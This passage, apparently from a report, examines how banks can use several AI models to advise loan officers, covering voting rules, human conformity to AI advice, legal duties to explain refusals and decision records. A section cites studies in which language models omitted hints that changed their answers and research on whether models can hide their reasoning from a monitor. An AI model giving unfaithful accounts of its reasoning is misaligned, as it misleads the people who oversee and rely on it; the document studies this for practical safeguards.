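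Li and Hai tested this choice on their 28 models. Setting the number of votes required according to the cost of each kind of error, instead of always using a majority, reduced the total cost of errors by about 13%. Also allowing for correlated errors increased the reduction to 15.7%. A bank should therefore work out what its errors cost before it pays for a complicated correlation model.

Weighting by track record gives more weight to models that have been right more often. For independent models, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, while two that are right 70% of the time get 0.85 each, so the first model outweighs the other two combined. With correlated models, the gain can be tiny; in Kohli's main test, weighting raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%.

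Using the best model alone may be better than taking a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. But it is hard to know beforehand which model is best. On 100 past loans, a model whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score from 72% to 88% by luck, and an update from the supplier may make its past results out of date. Hossain and colleagues suggest using about 100 cases with trusted answers to choose the voting rule. When they tried this on eight sets of factual questions, the method chose a plain majority every time.

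A judge model can read the reasons behind the votes, but it makes mistakes of its own. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. It also can't reward a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models similar to themselves. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, acting as judge, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%. If the judge shares a blind spot with the two models that recommend the loan, it may dismiss the third for the same bad reason. The bank should have the judge list the differences and leave the choice to the officer.

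### Working through a dissent

In the worked example, the lone dissenter is right in one split vote out of five. That isn't often enough to follow the dissenter automatically, but it easily justifies spending 15 minutes checking an 80,000-euro loan. The study of Colombian law gives another reason to keep dissents visible. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and on about one question in seven, some model had the right answer but the majority vote was wrong.

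The officer should first find the narrowest claim on which the outputs differ. The difference between "approve" and "refuse" is too broad to check. The refusal is based on the 60% customer, so the officer checks the two approvals for anything about that customer.

The next step is to check the claim against a source outside the panel. The firm's sales ledger is enough, though ideally the officer also compares it with the payments into the firm's bank account. If the firm invoiced 500,000 euros last year and 300,000 of that went to one customer, the dissenting model's figure is correct. A fourth model reading the same file isn't an outside source, and lawyers have made the mistake of checking AI output with AI. The model can still help the officer find the right page, as long as the officer then reads it.

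If the figure is right and neither approval mentions the customer, both approving models assessed the firm without considering its main risk, and their votes deserve little weight. The officer could give them the figure and ask again, but should treat the new answers as comments, since the models are no longer answering independently. If the ledger shows 16% instead of 60%, the main reason for the dissent was wrong, and the officer should check whether the dissenting model misread anything else.

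If one of the approvals did mention the customer and called the risk acceptable, the officer has to look for the next claim that can be checked. Suppose sales to this customer bring in 90,000 euros a year after direct costs, and the firm has 50,000 left after all its costs. Without the customer, it would lose 40,000 a year and couldn't repay the loan from its earnings. Approval therefore depends on the customer staying, and the contract will show how long the customer is committed to do so. If two years remain on the contract and the loan runs for five, the officer has to decide whether to accept the risk, lend less or refuse, and another vote among the models wouldn't settle that.

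The summary should keep the dissent in its original words, beside the 60% and the result of the officer's check, whatever that result is. Even if the dissent proves wrong, the next reader can see what somebody has already looked into.

A unanimous panel gives the officer no such starting point, so the officer has to look for evidence against its answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tried an automated version of this with medical questions. They took eight answers to each question from one small model and found that 100 of 746 unanimous results were wrong. They then had the system search medical texts for evidence against the unanimous answer and answer again. Across their tests, this overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong results and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. So the search was informative, but it did not overturn most of the wrong answers. A loan officer can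 take a simpler precaution by using the accounts to answer a few questions on every file, whether or not the models agree. One question should be how large the biggest customer is.

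## How people judge when several AIs advise them

An officer may know that three models can make the same mistake and still find it hard to disagree with all of them. Psychologists have studied how people respond to a unanimous group since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch had volunteers answer an easy visual question after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer. On average, the volunteers repeated the wrong answer in 37% of trials. Until recently, researchers who studied AI advice mostly gave people a single adviser, so their studies provide little evidence about how people respond to several.

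### One adviser, three or five

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, recruited 348 online workers, who each made 50 yes-or-no predictions. Some predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, some whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and some whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Participants first made their own prediction and rated their confidence in it. They then read the AI advice, with a short explanation for each piece, and made a final prediction.

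In the main experiment, 260 of the participants had one, three or five AI advisers. They were correct about 64% of the time before seeing any advice. Each AI was correct on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%.

People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

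These gains are modest, since anyone who copied a single AI on every case would have scored 70%. Participants on the income task barely beat that score with one adviser, and the typical participant on the dating task fell short of it even with three.

Tsuchiya and Baba think close splits explain why the larger panel didn't help. When five AIs split four to one, participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones on all three tasks. When the AIs split three to two, the final answers were no more accurate than the first ones.

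### What a single dissent changes

Agreement among the AIs affected participants more than the number of AIs did. The table shows what people with three advisers did when the majority contradicted their first answer.

| Task | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority | Switched to the right answer of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| Income, one AI dissenting | 60% | 46% |
| Income, all three agreeing | 21% | 90% |
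| Reoffending, one AI dissenting | 75% | 31% |
| Reoffending, all three agreeing | 42% | 54% |
| Dating, one AI dissenting | 65% | 37% |
| Dating, all three agreeing | 32% | 59% |

Participants were more willing to follow the panel when it was unanimous, whether it was right or wrong. They also became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after split advice. Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, but in the income task, participants who had the right answer gave it up about four times in five when all three AIs were wrong.

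One weakness of the comparison is that Tsuchiya and Baba didn't control when the AIs agreed, so the unanimous cases may have differed from the others in ways that also affected people. A profile that three AIs got wrong was probably misleading to the participants too, and those who first got it right may have been less sure of their answer.

A lone dissent also helped less reliably in the larger panel. On the reoffending task, participants kept a correct answer 58% of the time when five AIs disagreed with them and 50% of the time when four did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

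The advisers were quite unlike the chatbots a bank would use. Each was a decision tree, a simple program that makes a prediction by following a series of branching questions, and GPT-4o turned its reasons into sentences. The trees used the same few facts the participants had, so they could differ only in how they weighed them. In the loan case, the dissenting model may mention a customer the officer had overlooked, and reading its answer could then be more useful than these results suggest. But the participants were crowd workers making quick predictions about strangers, and a trained officer with the firm's accounts might be harder to sway.

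### When agreement is no evidence at all

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system judged each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. To deal with the problem of differing cases, the researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement was not evidence that the combined verdict was right.

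When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them made people follow correct advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. People rejected wrong advice 46.2% of the time if the disagreement was hidden and 46.7% if they could see it.

Nobody told participants which verdicts were right, so they could not know that agreement meant nothing here. Treating it as a good sign was a reasonable guess. Still, the result makes it more likely that visible agreement itself caused some of the conformity that Tsuchiya and Baba saw.

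This finding is evidence against the idea that displaying a dissent makes people careful. Perhaps a dissent mainly reinforces a view someone already holds. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all committed to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas Mishra and colleagues' participants saw the advice from the start. Neither experiment tested this explanation. The car study also used one system with different inputs, not several AIs, and its figures for wrong advice come from only eight cars with agreeing verdicts and eight with disagreeing ones.

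Some participants also read written explanations of the verdicts. The explanations improved accuracy, mostly by persuading people to follow correct advice more often. The researchers found no sign that the explanations helped people spot errors. Participants who saw everything were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the combined verdict. Both groups would have done better if they had always followed the combined verdict.

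Across the experiment, people rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. A bank might therefore get worse decisions if it urges its officers to disagree more without giving them something to check the advice against.

### Right answers with the wrong reasons

An officer can also agree with a recommendation but not with the reasons given for it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. They first used a questionnaire to measure each person's values, and then built three AI advisers around the answers:

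- One recommended the option that the person's values favoured, and gave reasons based on those values.
- Another recommended the same option for reasons based on a competing value.
- The last argued from the person's own values to the opposite option.

Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision. They chose it 40% of the time, about ten percentage points more than the adviser that shared only their decision. This preference weakened when they imagined using the advisers for new tasks. They wanted none of the advisers in 12% of choices about consulting one, but in 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf.

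These dilemmas had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show that such advisers improve decisions. The questionnaire predicted which option a person's values favoured, which may not be the one they would have picked. But the result suggests that people will listen to an unwelcome recommendation if it starts from something they care about. People may consider a dissent on the loan more fairly if it begins with whether the firm can repay.

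Agreement on the answer can also hide a bad reason. Suppose the officer wants to approve the loan because the large customer has a long contract, and one model's output recommends approval because the owner has an impressive CV. That output counts as a vote for approval, but it doesn't mention the contract. If the officer wouldn't accept the CV as a reason for lending, that vote shouldn't add to the officer's confidence.

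### Letting the person and the AI judge separately

If seeing advice distorts judgement, one solution is not to show it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person judges the case without AI advice and breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues compared this with ordinary AI advice using a simple model. Let *h* be the chance that a person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right. If everyone's errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

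*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the tie-breaker sides with the first person. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the AI.

Ordinary advice depends on how well people tell good advice from bad. Let *r* be the share of correct advice people accept when it contradicts them, and *w* the share of wrong advice they accept when it contradicts them. A person with an AI adviser is then right with probability

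*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*)*ar*

In the researchers' data, people accepted correct contrary advice only 34% of the time. They rejected wrong contrary advice 80% of the time, so *w*, the rate at which they accepted it, is 20%. Suppose an officer is right in 70% of cases and the AI in 80%. With ordinary advice, the officer's final decision is right in 56.0% + 11.2% + 8.2% = 75.4% of cases. With separate judgements and independent errors, the figure is 56.0% + 9.8% + 16.8% = 82.6%.

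The second figure is too optimistic because people tend to find the same cases hard as the AI. In the data, tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. With those rates, the 82.6% falls to 79.6%, about four points better than ordinary advice.

The measured advantage of separate judgement was similar, at 4.45 percentage points of accuracy across ten datasets. These covered more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. Separate judgement was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did clearly worse in three, all on a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people on their own did little better than chance and so were poor at breaking ties.

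Berger and colleagues paired up judgements that people had already made without AI help, rather than running the procedure on new cases. None of those people knew they were breaking a tie, and an officer who knew that a colleague and an AI disagreed might judge the file differently. The data also involve one AI at a time, so the bank would first have to reduce its panel's answers to one.

When the AI was wrong, the procedure scored about 12 points below ordinary advice. It still scored higher overall because the AIs were right 77% of the time. A bank would need to know that its own models were fairly accurate on loans before relying on the procedure.

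It also needs a second person in roughly 20–49% of cases. If a file takes 8 minutes to read, that adds an average of 1.6 to 3.9 minutes per case. The bank may be able to spare this time, especially if it saves its best lenders for the disputed files.

Accountability is a more serious problem. If the officer and the panel's majority both favour approval, the bank makes the loan without anyone reading the dissent about the customer who provides 60% of the revenue. If the tie-breaker overrules the first officer, the bank has to treat the tie-breaker as the decision-maker. For an 80,000-euro loan, the bank could keep the independent first judgement and have the officer read the outputs afterwards. Some of the measured advantage would probably disappear, because the officer would again have to tell good advice from bad.

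### Whether having to answer improves judgement

The case for naming an accountable person rests partly on the assumption that people take more care when they know they will have to explain themselves. The evidence supports this only under certain conditions.

Much of the evidence comes from research on *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other information. In *Automation*, a study for NASA, Skitka had 40 students fly a simulated aircraft with an aid they knew could be wrong and gauges they knew were always right. The aid's instructions contradicted the gauges six times, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions. Only one student followed none.

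*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In another small experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable to identify targets in a simulated battle. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were accountable for their work.

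The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Signing an appointment letter may therefore do little to improve the performance of an officer who doesn't already take the duty seriously.

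Feeling responsible isn't enough either. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants to rate how far responsibility for the outcome lay with the AI, on a scale from 0 to 6. Group averages ranged from 0.97 to 1.72. When all three AIs agreed on the income task, participants' final answers matched theirs 97% of the time, yet participants put most of the responsibility on themselves. They didn't have to justify their answers, however, so the result doesn't show how a real duty to explain would have affected them.

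How well people judge also depends on what they must answer for. Under *process accountability*, they must justify how they reached a decision, and under *outcome accountability*, they answer for how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviewed experiments comparing the two. Process accountability had better results in most of them. People who had to explain their process searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities better and were less likely to keep investing in a failing project. One proposed reason is that pressure over outcomes causes stress and gives people no guidance on how to be right.

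Patil and colleagues are cautious about applying this to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know which procedures their questioner would approve of, so they had to think through possible objections. Employees usually know, so they may choose whatever is easiest to defend. With a panel of AIs, that could well mean following the majority.

The benefit may also depend on the kind of judgement. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability improved judgement on tasks where people could weigh each piece of information separately, but not on tasks where the pieces interact. Lending decisions are often of the second kind, since a borrower's dependence on one customer is much more worrying if that customer's contract ends next month.

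The questioner's known preferences can distort decisions too. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger distinguished three ways in which people respond to having to explain themselves:

- If they know what the audience thinks and haven't committed themselves, they tend to adopt the audience's view.
- If they don't know what the audience thinks, they tend to consider more sides of the question.
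- If they have already committed to a position, they tend to look for arguments that defend it.

*Do the Right Thing* reports that in a simulated meeting, advertising professionals who were accountable for their choices sometimes favoured information that would please the people they answered to over the most accurate information. If the credit-risk team shows that it prefers unanimous approvals, officers will probably give a dissenting output less attention. The team should ask how the officer weighed the outputs without hinting at the answer it wants. Tone may also matter, since Patil and colleagues note that asking people to help explain their view sends a different message from demanding that they defend it. Researchers haven't fully tested how this difference affects decisions.

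Research with current AI hasn't yet settled whether the older findings hold. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, ran a randomised experiment on ways of dividing responsibility for a diagnosis, which is a different question from whether having to answer for it at all makes a doctor more careful. In April 2026, Dharanikota and Ilango registered *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a set of experiments meant to separate the effects of who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors the AI's performance, and whether users can challenge its outputs. The results would help a bank decide which of the three to strengthen, but the registration contains only the plan.

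### An order for reading the outputs

Together, the experiments suggest an order in which the officer should read the loan file and the three outputs, though the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | What the officer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Own view first | Reads the file and notes a provisional answer, the main reason and a level of confidence | Researchers have tested this with single AIs, but not with panels |
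| Outputs separately | Reads each output in full before seeing how the models voted | Inference |
| Dissent before summary | Checks the disputed claim, then reads the judge model's summary | Inference, with mixed results from related experiments |
| Account for the change | Names the fact that changed or confirmed the first view | Inference from research on accountability |
| Second officer, for large disputed loans | Passes the file to a colleague who hasn't seen the outputs | Reanalysis of existing data, with one AI at a time |

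Judging first gives the officer something to compare with the panel's answer. The best direct evidence comes from a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think before accepting AI advice, including asking for their own decision first. Taken together, these methods reduced *overreliance* (following AI advice when it is wrong). Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments can't show how much judging first helps, because every participant did it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) can't either, because all 400 participants attempted its logic and estimation problems before seeing a language model's advice.

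Writing down a first view has a drawback. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who had already formed a view rejected correct contrary advice about two times in three. Knowing they will have to justify themselves might make officers even more stubborn if they feel committed to what they wrote. The bank should therefore store the first view as a provisional note and make clear that changing it for a good reason counts as good work.

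Reading the outputs separately is meant to keep the officer from seeing a tally such as "two of three recommend approval" before any of the reasons. Tsuchiya and Baba presented the advice one piece at a time but did not compare this with showing it all at once. A tool could also vary the order from file to file so that the same model doesn't always have the advantage of being read first.

The evidence for putting the dissent before the summary is less clear. People with three advisers were more likely to keep a correct answer when one AI dissented, but in the car experiment, showing disagreement didn't help anyone catch errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining the conflict. In the loan case, the tool could open with the statement that only one of the three outputs includes the claim that a single customer provides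 60% of revenue. That would give the officer a specific claim to check against the sales ledger, which a coloured label reading "models disagree" would not.

The provisional note matters most when the panel is unanimous, because the officer is then under the most pressure to conform. An officer who wrote "refuse" and then reads three recommendations to approve should look in them for a fact that justifies changing the answer. If there is none, the number of models in favour is a poor reason to change it.

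Writing the note and accounting for any change might add two minutes per file. At 16 minutes per file instead of 14, the officer could review 30 files a day instead of 34. The bank can test whether this is worthwhile on old files with known errors. Half the officers would note their own view before seeing the outputs, and the other half would see the outputs first. The bank should count both how often officers keep a correct view when the panel is wrong and how often they accept a correction when the panel is right, because a gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

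## Explaining the decision and keeping the record

Suppose the loan officer reads the file, the three AI outputs and the large customer's contract, then offers the firm 40,000 euros instead of 80,000. When the firm's owner asks why, the officer could describe how the models work, repeat the reasons in the AI outputs, or give the officer's own reasons. Only the officer's own reasons explain the decision, although people call all three explanations.

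### How the model worked, what it wrote and why the officer decided

Researchers can partly explain the computation behind a model's output by tracing activity inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

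A model's stated reasons may therefore not accurately describe how it reached its output, but they can still be good reasons. The school method does give 95, and the dissenting model's point about the 60% customer is worth knowing whether or not it led the model to recommend refusal.

A complete trace of the dissenting model's computation would explain why it output "refuse", but not whether the bank should lend or why the officer offered half the money. The models' stated reasons are closer to the explanation the owner wants, but they conflict, and none of the models proposed 40,000 euros. The officer can give a model's reason as their own only if they checked it and relied on it. They can learn about the 60% from a model, as long as they then confirm it in the sales ledger.

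### What lenders must explain in the EU

A leading EU ruling on explaining automated decisions concerned a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian phone company refused the contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically assessed the customer's credit. Her credit score was good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. The court that had to enforce this finding then asked the EU's highest court what the agency should do in practice.

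The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to reach an automated decision (press office summary, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The description must let the person understand which of their data the organisation used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The judges suggested that it may help to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If an organisation believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

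A bank that let a panel of language models decide would struggle to satisfy the words "actually applied". Forwarding a model's description of its own reasoning would hardly be enough. The bank could, however, change the customer's share of revenue from 60% to 30%, run each model several times with each figure, and report whether the recommendations changed.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from Europe's main consumer lobby, argues that an explanation must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and complain about it. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation is detailed enough, because an applicant who doesn't know that the bank used an old address can't ask for a correction.

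The ruling covers decisions that a machine has in effect made. When an officer decides, the AI Act may apply instead. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". They have this right even if a human was involved, as long as the decision seriously affects them and the deployer made it "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, such as one that judges people's creditworthiness.

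Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that Article 86's added value is questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. Article 86 probably adds most when an officer decides on a loan with AI advice, because the GDPR right discussed in the ruling applies only to automated decisions.

It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but didn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. The right therefore seems to be in force before the rules that determine which systems it covers. A bank would be wise to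 answer requests anyway.

Consumers have had a clearer right since 20 November 2026, when the rules of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. If a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, they can ask for a person to intervene. They can get an explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part, give their view and ask for a review. "Involves" is much broader than the GDPR's "solely", so the right would cover a panel that only advises the officer. But the directive only protects people who borrow for private purposes, so it wouldn't cover the firm's loan even if its owner were a sole trader.

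Limited companies have an older, less well-known right to an explanation. Under Article 431 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, banks must explain their rating decisions to small firms and other corporate loan applicants on request, and in writing if asked.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American law is more direct about reasons. Regulation B, which implements the country's ban on discrimination in lending, also covers businesses that apply for credit. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender must notify businesses with revenue above $1 million within a reasonable time, and they must ask in writing within 60 days if they want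 the reasons.

The lender can't just cite its internal policies or write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "Two of three models recommended refusal" would probably fail because it, too, gives the applicant no information about the application.

The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If a person made the judgement, those factors must be ones "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". An officer who read only a merged summary that left out the 60% customer therefore couldn't cite that customer as the reason for refusing. The Federal Reserve's version of the regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also bars a lender from ticking the nearest reason on a standard form if it wasn't the real one.

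The commentary also covers lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement. If the score alone rules out the applicant, the reasons for refusal must come from the score. If the score is borderline and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and that person's judgement. By analogy, a bank that let a unanimous panel of models refuse loans and sent split votes to an officer would need to know which factors the models had used, even when the officer made the decision. If the panel consists of language models, the bank may not know which factors they used.

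In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular saying that lenders that use complex algorithms must still give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The agency's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the regulation itself still requires lenders to give those reasons.

Regulation B requires less than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling in one respect, because a lender must name the factor but needn't explain how it counted against the applicant. The CFPB's sample letter lists reasons as brief as "type of occupation", which is specific but doesn't help the applicant much.

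| Borrower | Who decides | Main rule | What the lender must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer in the EU | An officer with automated help, or a machine | Consumer Credit Directive | The assessment, and the logic, risks and effect of the automated part |
| Sole trader in the EU | In effect, a machine | GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| Sole trader in the EU | An officer using high-risk AI | AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
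| Limited company in the EU | Either | Capital Requirements Regulation | The bank's rating decision, on request |
| Consumer or business in the US | Either | Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for a refusal |

### Do people know their own reasons?

People can follow a rule to give their real reasons only if they know what those reasons are. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't. In one of their studies, 52 people compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices largely by working out what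 would plausibly cause them, much as an observer would.

In a 2005 experiment on what they called *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had.

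People can also defend reversed opinions, which matter more than a quick choice of a face. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed two of the moral statements that 160 people had just rated in a survey. When the participants then discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversals, and many argued for the opposite of their original view.

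These experiments don't show that people never know why they decided something. The people choosing between stockings had no real difference to cite, whereas an officer can point to a contract with two years left. But an officer may sincerely attribute an approval to the accounts when the agreement of three models influenced it more.

How much this matters depends on who is asking. The credit-risk team mainly wants to know whether the stated reasons support the loan, and can check that against the file without knowing what the officer was thinking. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know what really caused the refusal, because a respectable reason could hide a bad one. One explanation can't settle that, but comparing files can help. If the officer refuses restaurants because they depend on one customer, yet approves builders that are just as dependent on one, the bank should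 doubt the stated reason.

### Do models report theirs?

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by changing one detail of the question and asking again, which is hard to do with a loan officer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to answer A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for choosing A.

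Later models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so a bank shouldn't apply these percentages to its own panel.

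A model's written reasoning can be more informative when the task is hard. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when they needed to write out the steps to complete the task. A model that has to calculate the firm's cash flow over five years may therefore reveal more about how it reached its answer than one that only gives an opinion on the owner's character. But the reasoning can still leave out something important, and many chat products show only a summary of it.

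The bank can run a version of the hint test itself. It could add a line saying that the head of lending likes the firm to some old files, and see whether any model becomes more favourable. If one does but its report omits the line, officers should know that its stated reasons can leave out something that influenced its assessment.

### Reasons that an AI writes afterwards

A well-written justification from a chatbot is not evidence that the decision had good reasons. An officer with 30 files to finish will be tempted to enter "40,000 euros, two years" and ask a chatbot to write the justification, which will probably be clearer than the officer's own. But the chatbot can argue just as fluently for lending 80,000 euros or for refusing the loan, as the officer can see by asking for all three justifications.

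The draft may also cite a fact the officer never considered, such as a fall in the industry's sales. Under Regulation B, that would be an inaccurate reason even if sales had fallen. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that the officer might sincerely accept the draft as a description of their own thinking, although those experiments didn't use AI drafts.

The officer could write rough notes first, listing the facts they relied on and the checks they made, and then let an AI tidy them. This would be better than banning AI drafting, which would be hard to enforce and would penalise officers who write badly. The bank should keep the original notes so that an auditor can see whether the AI added a reason. If the AI finds a real problem the officer had missed, the officer should reopen the decision instead of adding the problem to the explanation.

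### Two explanations of the loan

An officer who had approved the full loan without looking into the dissent might write:

> Three leading AI models assessed the application. Two of the three recommended approval, so the bank approved the loan.

This would fit any application that received the same vote. It includes no facts about the firm and doesn't show that anyone read the recommendation to refuse. The credit-risk team can check only the vote count.

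The officer who offered 40,000 euros could instead write:

> The firm asked for 80,000 euros over five years, and I offered 40,000 over two. One customer accounts for 300,000 of its 500,000 euros in annual sales, which I confirmed in the sales ledger and in payments to the firm's bank account. That customer's contract has two years left. Without the customer, the firm would lose about 40,000 euros a year and couldn't repay us from its earnings. Before I read the AI outputs, I expected to approve the full loan, because the firm has 50,000 euros a year left after all its costs and repayments would take about 19,000. Model A recommended approval and didn't mention the customer. Model B mentioned the customer but assumed the contract would continue, and I found nothing in the file to support that. Model C recommended refusal because of the customer. I agreed that the firm depends on that customer,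 but it can repay a smaller loan while the contract lasts, so I didn't refuse. I would have lent the full amount if the contract had covered all five years, or if other customers had brought in about 59,000 euros a year more after direct costs. I didn't check the large customer's finances.

The repayment figures assume 7% interest. The 59,000 euros is the 40,000 the firm would lose without the customer plus the 19,000 it would owe the bank each year. The smaller loan costs about 21,500 a year, which the firm can afford while the contract lasts. Repaying the full 80,000 in two years would cost about 43,000 a year and leave the firm with only 7,000.

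A reader can disagree with this explanation, which is a good sign. The credit-risk team might think the officer should have checked the customer's finances, or that two years is still too long. The admission in the explanation's last sentence is uncomfortable, but if the customer goes bankrupt next spring, nobody will have to guess whether the officer checked the finances.

The owner needs a much shorter version. The letter could explain that one customer supplies 60% of sales under a contract with two years left, and that a longer contract or more business from other customers could justify a larger loan. It should add that AI models analysed the application and that a named officer checked the facts and decided. The owner probably doesn't need to know the difference between Model A and Model B, though the credit-risk team does.

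### What the record should contain

The officer's explanation can only be as good as the material it draws on. A *decision record* stores what the officer asked, what each AI returned, what the officer decided and why. The software can save most of this automatically as the officer works.

| Field | What it contains for this loan | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Case | The application, the amount requested and the officer's name | Software |
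| Models | The provider, exact version and settings of each model, and whether it could search the web | Software |
| Prompt | The exact question and every document each model received | Software |
| Outputs | All three in full, plus the judge model's instructions and summary if there was one | Software |
| Times | When each output arrived, when the officer opened it and when the officer decided | Software |
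| First view | "Approve. Profit covers repayments. 70% confident." | Officer, before opening the outputs |
| Checks | Sales ledger, bank payments and contract, with the results; customer's finances not checked | Officer |
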